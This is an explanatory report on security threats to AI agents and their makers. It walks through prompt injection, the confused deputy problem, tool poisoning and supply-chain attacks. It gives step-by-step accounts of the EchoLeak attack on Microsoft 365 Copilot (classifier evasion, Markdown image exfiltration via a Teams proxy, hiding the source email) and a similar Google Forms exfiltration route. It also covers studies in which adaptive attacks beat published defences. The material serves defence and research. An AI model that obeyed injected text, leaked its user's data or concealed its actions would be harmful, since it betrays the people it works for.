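# New security threats from deployed AI agents and expanding AI companies

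## Attack surfaces, AI agents and the people who warn about them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can take actions as well as write text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on nearly the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. Companies now sell agents that answer email, browse the web, and write and install software, usually with access to the accounts of the person or firm they work for. Security researchers study what an outsider can do with that access. They also study the companies that build agents, which rely on other people's software and outside suppliers. An attacker who cannot trick an agent may still reach it or its maker through one of those suppliers.

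Security engineers call this kind of exposure an attack surface. In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A compiler, the program that translates code a person has written into code a machine can run, is a simple example. It reads a source file, may accept the name of a second file for notes to the programmer, and writes its results to disk with whatever permissions the operating system gives it. An attacker has those points and few others to work with, and a careful engineer can list them.

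An agent has more entry points for an attacker than a compiler does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government cyber agencies, treats an agent's tools, outside data sources and memory as separate components that each widen the attack surface. Unlike a compiler's entry points, most of an agent's accept ordinary language, so software cannot check the input against a grammar and reject whatever does not fit.

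### One task, step by step

*SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), uses an example to show where agents are open to attack. A user asks a coding assistant to find some popular Python projects and set one up on the user's computer. The assistant can browse the web and type commands into a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer.

The software surrounding the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. Nearly all of this comes from people the user has reason to trust, although the tool descriptions come from whoever wrote the tools.

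The model then produces a tool call, a request in a set format to open a web page that lists popular projects. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the request, and can check it first or refuse it. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output needs checking before it runs.

The software may need a credential to carry out the call. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity and carries its permissions. The software needs one to read a private code repository or a mailbox, but not to fetch a public page. A shell command normally runs with the user's own rights on the machine, which often include permission to read any keys stored there.

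Next the software adds the text of the page, which a stranger wrote, to the prompt, and the model reads it along with everything else. The loop then repeats, with a longer prompt each time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's own coding agent, describes the same growth and mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A user who typed one sentence may therefore have an agent working from hundreds of pieces of text that the user has never seen.

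In Dehghantanha's example, the agent picks a project, downloads it and reads its introductory file. An attacker has added a line to that file telling the AI to download and run a program. If the agent's software puts the file in the prompt without a safeguard, the model may turn that line into a shell command. Outside code also runs without any trick on the model, because setting up the project runs code its developers wrote and may install more software by people whom neither they nor the user have met.

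### Data and instructions

The line in the introductory file is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The name dates from September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reported experiments by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt. The model printed the taunt. Goodside was both the user and the attacker, and the only harm was a silly answer.

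In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's model will retrieve, without ever prompting the model directly. They built working demonstrations against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. From the browser's sidebar, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when a human reader could not see them. An attacker could also email an automated assistant, hide text in a passage that a user would copy and paste, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The team also foresaw a worm, since an assistant that both reads and sends email could forward the injected text to other mailboxes. The demonstrations showed what was possible, but they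 had no victims, and agents with real permissions were still rare.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two attacks dismiss prompt injection because they don't see a chatbot embarrassing its maker as their problem.

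*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why models are vulnerable to prompt injection. In its example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score each candidate's CV, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's question and the candidate's text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a likely next token from all of them. Nothing in that computation ensures that only the recruiter's text is treated as instructions.

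David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Carelessly built websites used to paste a visitor's text straight into a command, so a visitor could type SQL and make the database run it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and pass the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no separate slot for outside text. Developers can mark such text with tags, train models to rank some instructions above others, or run a detector over incoming material. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but sees them all as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

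That argument is based on how models work and is not a proof. Training could in principle make failures rare, though how rare would have to be measured. But an attacker can rephrase and try again with almost no effort. Willison points out that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security. David C's conclusion also applies only to the model. The software around the model can still block a request, using fixed rules that no wording will change.

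### Borrowed permissions

An attacker can benefit from injecting instructions into an agent because the agent may have permissions that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's engineers wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

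Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. Its code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody later granted the extra permission. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the engineers who installed it and the user who ran it, and could not specify which authority it was using when it wrote a file. He proposed replacing file names with what he called capabilities. A capability identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file would have none to pass to the compiler.

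An agent that reads a stranger's email while logged in as its owner is in much the same position as the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The confusion was not inherent in Hardy's compiler, which wrote files at known places in its code where a programmer could state whose authority applied. In an agent, the request to write a file comes from a model that has mixed the owner's words with the stranger's, so there is no line of code where a programmer could state this.

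One piece of advice is to limit what an agent may do while it handles a stranger's text. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is clear, but it would make assistants less useful. An assistant that followed it could not look through its owner's files while reading an outsider's message, and people buy assistants largely to do both at once.

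The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical firm that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The firm's logs show what looks like a trusted agent's usual work, which delays discovery. The attacker has to craft the requests with some care, but the loss is large because the firm gave the agent more access than the job needed.

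### The lethal trifecta

In a June 2025 post, Willison argued that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He called this combination, which a non-specialist can check for, the "lethal trifecta". An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the model follows it, collects the private data, and sends it to the attacker.

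The outgoing channel is the easiest of these to overlook. Any tool that can request a web address can send out stolen text, even one that only loads images, because the text can be included in the address, where the server's owner can read it. A link the user clicks can do the same. A single tool may also supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments anyone can write, open private repositories, and publish changes where outsiders would see them.

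His evidence was a list of products in which researchers had shown the attack. He listed 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. He added three from the weeks before he wrote, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where researchers found the EchoLeak flaw. The list shows that the weakness was common and that no single company was to blame. Because the cases were researchers' reports to vendors, they don't establish that anyone stole data this way. Nearly all the vendors fixed their products quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as open to injected instructions as before.

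A vendor can make that repair in a product whose parts it controls, but it can do much less for a user who connects tools from several sources. Each added tool can create several new paths for a leak, as the following example shows, using this report's own count rather than a published one. An agent might read incoming email and web pages (2 untrusted sources), have access to a mail archive and a customer database (2 private stores), and be able to send email and request web addresses (2 outgoing channels). A leak needs one of each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths. If the user then connects a shared calendar that outsiders can write to, a folder of contracts, and a chat service the agent can post in, the number of components rises from 6 to 9 and the number of paths from 8 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Removing every outgoing channel reduces the number of paths to zero, which is the arithmetic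 behind Willison's advice to avoid the combination altogether.

The number of paths doesn't measure risk. Permission checks will block some paths, others will lead to data nobody wants, and an agent with one unguarded path is in more danger than an agent with 27 guarded ones. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with no outgoing channel could still follow an attacker's instruction to delete a firm's records or pay a false invoice.

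### Packages, pipelines, servers and skills

The attacks described so far change what an agent reads. Dehghantanha separately discusses attacks that tamper with the software an agent depends on. These supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software or a supplier they already trust, and they threaten AI companies as much as their customers.

A package is a reusable piece of software that programmers download from a registry, a public service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The packages a program needs to work are its dependencies. Packages have dependencies too, so a team that chooses ten packages may install hundreds, most of them by authors it doesn't know. The usual installation tools can also run a package's code during installation, before the program uses the package.

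A build pipeline is the automated system that tests a project's code, assembles it and publishes the result. It needs registry credentials to publish, so anyone who gains control of the pipeline can release software under the project's name. Users' machines may then install the new version automatically.

Agents have added two further kinds of component. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The server supplies each tool's description and results, and both go into the model's prompt. An attacker who controls either one can hide instructions there, a technique known as tool poisoning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they warn of squatting, where an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one,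 or a similar name.

A skill is a downloadable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent how to do a task. With skills, the distinction between content and component mostly disappears. A user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions, so an attacker who writes one doesn't need to disguise orders as data. Researchers have already counted malicious skills in the public registries.

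Many of these threats predate AI agents. Attackers were already tampering with packages, and Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws of a familiar type in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. Each flaw would let an attacker run code on the machine. Agents add speed and a lack of supervision, whereas a person installing a package may at least notice that it is unfamiliar.

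### Who issues the warnings

Academic researchers have written most about attacks on the model and about prompt injection. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes to become apparent. Slow attacks that spread through other agents, the market in tools and packages, or gaps in oversight made up 6.3% of the classifications, though Chu considers them the most severe threats. The figure calls for some caution because one person did all the classifying, without a second reader, and the search left out most vendor advisories and hacker conference talks. Practitioners often publish there first, so they may know more about these attacks than the papers suggest.

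Academics benefit from novelty, and their language can overstate the evidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) equates any untrusted text that an agent retrieves with executable code. But a computer runs code every time, whereas a model follows injected instructions only some of the time, and the practical risk depends largely on how often.

Government agencies worry most about permissions and accountability. NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, announced it a day later, alongside partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want human approval for high-stakes actions, an approved list of tools and versions, and logs that the agent cannot alter.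 They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary before giving it to an agent. The guidance deliberately relies mostly on established security practice, because the agencies would rather apply existing rules to agents than create a separate discipline.

These agencies have no product to sell, but they answer for national infrastructure. They will take more blame for a breach they failed to foresee than for a useful tool that nobody adopted, so they are likely to lean towards caution. Their scenarios are illustrations, not recorded incidents. However, they observe in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so organisations there have evidently gone well past low-risk tasks, or soon will.

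AI developers know their own agents best, but they also have to sell them. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison looked for an explanation of how the company was handling prompt injection and found that the launch post mostly referred readers to a July document about a different feature. Within days, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published a long post that addressed the problem by name (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). Developers also warn about criminals and spies who use their models for attacks. Chu cites Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign that attackers had run largely through AI. This danger is different from an attack on someone's agent, and such disclosures also advertise how capable the model is.

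Security vendors warn about nearly everything, and each new part of the attack surface is a potential market for them. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to detect injected instructions, and David C warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can stop them. Vendors' commercial interest does not make their findings false. They employ people to take malicious packages apart, and they see attacks on their customers that no academic will see. Their technical reports are most useful when an outsider can check them, for example because the vendor has named the affected versions or the attacked company has confirmed the account.

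Vendors' surveys are weaker evidence. One found that 92% of security professionals are concerned about AI agents. This probably reflects the mood in the profession, but it counts a respondent who has read some alarming articles the same as one whose agent sent customer records to a thief. Worrying about new software is also part of these respondents' job, so some concern is to be expected. To estimate harm, one would need to know how many agents were in use, how often people tried to attack them, and what the victims lost.

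## The email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal company data through its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711. The two companies disclosed it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Ravia (2025), who heads the research group that found the flaw, gives the fullest account of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the public record but did not try to reproduce the attack.

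### What Copilot could read

Copilot answers employees' questions inside Outlook, Teams and the other Office applications. It first searches the material the employee can open, including their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. It then adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model (GPT-4 at the time, according to Ravia) writes an answer from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about company documents that were not in its training data.

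Only employees can question Copilot, so an outsider can't instruct it directly. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches the employee's mailbox along with other company data. The attacker's email needed only text, not an attachment or malicious program.

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it succeeds without the victim opening a file or following a link. EchoLeak was zero-click in this sense, though the victim did have to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's account it fetches the attacker's email while looking for material to answer a question, which could be about something else. Since people with Copilot use it in their normal work, an attacker would usually only have had to wait for the victim to ask it something.

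### From the inbox to the prompt

The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Ravia's team did not know whether Copilot worked this way but assumed that it did. If so, Copilot would retrieve an email about one subject only when the victim asked about that subject.

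The researchers therefore wrote one very long email, expecting the software to split it into pieces. They repeated the same instructions under headings on everyday personnel matters, such as how to take leave, so that each piece would match a different set of questions. They also considered making the pieces less similar to one another by altering random characters, which a language model can usually read past. In a test on one of OpenAI's text-matching models, this made a passage score as less similar to its original than greeting cards are to the philosophy of science. They did not use this method because they could not see which matching model Copilot used. Ravia says that the simpler method worked for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many emails a real attacker would have needed to send.

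Microsoft had put a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, in front of the model. It was meant to recognise injected instructions and block them. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Work email is full of requests to find a document or summarise a project, and a classifier that blocked them all would make the assistant useless for email. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

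Once the email was in the prompt, its instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information available to it and put that information in a web address. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use the organisation's internal data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with high privileges no matter who starts it, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

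The attacker could take anything in the model's context, which includes the conversation so far, the passages retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The context holds only some of what the employee could open, so the material exposed depended on what the employee asked. A question about a planned merger might have brought up far more worth stealing than one about holiday allowance.

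### From the prompt to the attacker's server

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers first tried to get the data out by having the model end its answer with a link to the attacker's website, with the stolen text in the address.

Microsoft had anticipated this and filtered external links out of Copilot's answers. The model formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the interface turns into headings, links and images. A Markdown link usually has its address directly after the link's text, and Microsoft's filter removed links in that form. In the reference style, a label follows the text and the address appears elsewhere in the document. The filter missed these links, but the interface still made them clickable, which gave the researchers an attack that needed one click.

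The attack needed no click when it used an image, because a browser requests images without asking the user. The filter had the same gap for images as for links, so the model could include an image in its answer with the stolen data in the image's address. The browser would request that address as soon as the answer appeared.

A third defence, Copilot's content security policy, blocked that request. Web developers use such a policy to tell the browser where a page may load material from. Copilot's policy allowed images from nearly 30 addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, but not from the attacker's server.

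So the researchers looked for an approved service that would pass the request on. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a service in Microsoft Teams that fetches content from any web address without requiring an invitation. The policy allowed the browser to request the image through Teams but didn't restrict Teams's own requests, so Teams contacted the attacker's server using the address that held the stolen data.

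Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led the victim to the strange email. The researchers prevented this with a line asking the "recipient" not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

### Where the chain could have been cut

The attack used all three parts of the lethal trifecta, as Willison (2025) noted on the day of the disclosure. Copilot's search gave it access to private data, the mailbox contained a stranger's text, and the image provided a way to send the data out.

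Keeping strangers' text away from private data is more practical than removing that data, since access to it is the reason to buy Copilot. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the user asks for it. The attacker's email would then not have reached the prompt when an employee asked about an internal project. But employees often want to use internal sources and outside email together, for example to check a customer's complaint against the contract. The separation would also fail if an employee copied the attacker's text into an internal document.

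The simplest single change would have been to stop the interface from loading any image whose address the model had written. This would have stopped the zero-click attack regardless of what the email said or how the model responded to it, though users would have lost some pictures in their answers. An attacker could still have tried the version with a link, so Microsoft would also have needed to remove external links in every form the interface could display. Blocking only the Teams service would have broken this chain, but the attacker could have searched the rest of the approved list for a similar service.

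Reddy and Gujral reach much the same view in a table that compares eight kinds of defence against the steps of the attack. They expect a strict content security policy or human approval to stop the zero-click leak, and they expect labelling untrusted text in the prompt to fail. The table is based on reasoning rather than tests, and it sometimes contradicts their text. For example, the table lists the internal-only default as failing to stop the leak, but they write in the text that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer internal questions. The text seems right for this attack, because the model cannot follow an instruction it never receives.

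Companies that left Copilot's default settings in place were exposed, but it is less clear whether they could have protected themselves by changing them. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page by the same group, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and mentions that organisations can set it to ignore external email. That option may have come with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options of this kind.

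Microsoft (2025) set out its general approach to indirect injection in July, a month after the disclosure. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It also says that Microsoft designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get through. This is sensible, but two of the defences that failed against EchoLeak, the link filter and the content security policy, were deterministic. Their fixed rules had gaps that an attacker could exploit every time. The advantage of such rules is that engineers can close a gap once they learn of it, whereas a classifier retrained on one deceptive email may still miss the next.

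### Severity, repair and customers

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, repeats that score. The US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw "high", at 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score is based on the assumption that the harm stays within the flawed component and that the attacker alters nothing. Microsoft probably assumed otherwise on both points, as it did for a later Copilot flaw that it also scored 9.3. Both scores measure how bad an attack could be and are little evidence of whether anyone carried one out.

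Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the fix took five months, which he considered very long for a flaw like this. He said that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, and that some of the time went to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of problem to them. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft finished the work in May. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

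Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and lists "No" under "Exploited". Aim also knew of no affected customers. There is no good reason to think Microsoft's statement is false, but outsiders cannot easily check it, because the requests to the attacker's server would have gone through Microsoft's service and Microsoft holds the records. The statement to Goldman did not describe how Microsoft had searched those records or how far back.

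EchoLeak therefore has no confirmed victims. The researchers who successfully demonstrated it on the real product are the only people known to have extracted data with it. This is easy to miss in the literature because Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their full title and describe an injection "weaponized" to steal data in their introduction.

### Whether the flaw was Microsoft's alone

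Gruss blames how people build agents in general, because agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Aim had a commercial reason to say so, since it was selling guardrails for every company's agents, not just Microsoft's. But some of the faults were clearly Microsoft's own. Its filter missed one style of link in Copilot's answers, and the company approved a Teams service that would fetch any address.

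But the general method was not new, as Willison's list of earlier cases shows. Embrace The Red's earlier post *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* mentions leaks through images in Bing Chat, Claude and ChatGPT. Microsoft and Anthropic had fixed theirs, while OpenAI had declined to. Ravia's claim that the Copilot flaw was the first zero-click flaw of its kind is narrower. It compares the flaw with attacks that required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or that let the attacker take only certain data.

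A case published in January 2026 is a better test, because by then any developer could have read about EchoLeak. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that a malicious email could make the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email application, send other messages from the same inbox to an attacker. The user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail and did not need to open the malicious email. The attacker did not need to guess the user's question, because a search for the last hour's mail would return every email that had arrived in that hour, including the malicious one.

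The data left Superhuman by a very similar route. Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Google lets people put answers to a form in a web address, and opening the address submits them. The injected text made the assistant write an image with an address of this kind that contained the user's emails, and the browser submitted the form when it tried to load the image. PromptArmor's researchers obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in one response, and parts of more than 40 in another test. Willison (2026) also identified the policy's approval of the Google domain as the root cause.

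Each company had approved a legitimate domain, but a service on that domain would forward or store whatever a stranger's request contained. Large domains host many services, and the person who writes the policy may not know about all of them. PromptArmor also found that Superhuman's assistant could open any web address while searching the web, so an attacker could have leaked the data without an image, even if the image policy had been fixed.

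Superhuman responded much faster than Microsoft had. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features that Monday, released a first repair the next day, and continued making repairs into January. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits from finding such flaws, but it published the steps of the attack and a dated timeline, and it gives Superhuman credit. It describes its own tests and reports no theft from a real user.

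PromptArmor later found the Google Forms route in OpenAI's Codex, which by then could read a user's email as well as write code. The firm's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* says that PromptArmor reported the problem in April 2026 and that OpenAI has since fixed it.

In October 2025, after repairing EchoLeak, Microsoft published another Copilot flaw with the same title and score, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists as not exploited. The entry does not explain the attack, so it may have worked quite differently. Even so, a stranger could still get data out of Copilot after Microsoft had spent months on EchoLeak and had good reason to search for similar flaws.

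## Tests of defences against hidden instructions

Vendors usually repair flaws like EchoLeak by closing the route the data took. A more general repair would stop the model from following a stranger's instructions. Researchers and security firms have proposed many ways to do this, often reporting near-perfect test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences and got past all of them, most with a success rate above 90%. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which would all benefit from a defence that worked.

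### Twelve defences

Ten of the 12 target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a passage optimised by a program to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that read the main model's input or output and block anything that looks like an attack.

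Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information the attacker supposedly doesn't have. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails to repeat it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the incoming text probably caused it, so MELON flags the call.

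The developers of these defences had mostly tested them on fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Each of their attacks proposes some text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, revises the most promising candidates, and repeats. In one version, a program calculates which words to swap from the model's internals. In another, an attacking model trains on its own successes and failures. The version they used most against agents is a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts for up to 800 tries. People can also follow these steps by hand.

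The search succeeded in 76% of cases against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence. After the team gave it a description of MELON, the search adapted by making the planted instruction apply only while the agent was doing the user's real task. The agent then made the harmful call in the first run but not in the second, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The table gives the team's results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent uses tools such as email, a calendar and chat, and attackers plant text in what it reads. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

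| Defence | User's tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
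| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

The gap is as wide for defences whose own developers had published results. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time. They made the model do a different task from the one requested with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model. They also beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case they tried, and RPO in 98% of cases.

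Some of the defences also made the agent much less useful. The share of tasks Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard, partly because the detectors mistook harmless text for attacks. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate to 71%, the lowest in the table for Gemini, but few customers would accept that loss of usefulness in return. The team still thinks detectors are easy enough to install to be worth having against careless attackers.

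### People against the same defences

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a web form, watched the agent react, and scored more points for shorter attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the search had also tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

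Most individual submissions failed. About 1% to 2% succeeded against GPT-5 when it was protected by MELON. The study counts a defence as broken if an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds, so a defence can stop 98 attacks out of 100 and still count as broken. The success rates for single submissions are too noisy to rank the defences. On one task, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it.

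The experiments gave the attacker advantages that a real one might lack. After each try against a detector, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not see. But a criminal can buy the same assistant, practise on their own account, and send the victim only the version that worked. The study does not measure how often ordinary criminals would succeed, but it gives good reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

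### A competition with 13 models

Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted a later competition with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. It compared models with one another, with the vendors' extra filters switched off. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

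To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful, and in nearly every scenario it also had to leave the agent's final answer looking normal. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker has sent an email that looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The agent's log would record what happened, but few users read those logs.

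Every model failed some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, but participants still found a working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if they thought it had worked. Successes made up 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attacks, four times their share of all attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission would be very misleading.

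More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training methods matter more than general ability. They also reran successful attacks on other models. They kept 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models after small changes.

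The participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But each attack had only one turn to work, and an attacker who could respond to the agent might do better. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it proposed the competition, some of its employees are co-authors, and its models had the lowest rates. The ranking is probably still sound, because the participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

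### The rates that developers publish

Developers now publish injection rates for their own models, usually in a system card, a report released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But the model refused malicious requests from its user less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to injection and resistance to misuse are separate abilities, so a company can improve one without improving the other.

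According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A browser agent looks at web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser, often on sites where the user is logged in. It reads more text written by strangers than almost any other kind of agent, and Anthropic says it can do many things an attacker would want, including filling in forms and downloading files. A true attack success rate near zero would therefore be a major advance.

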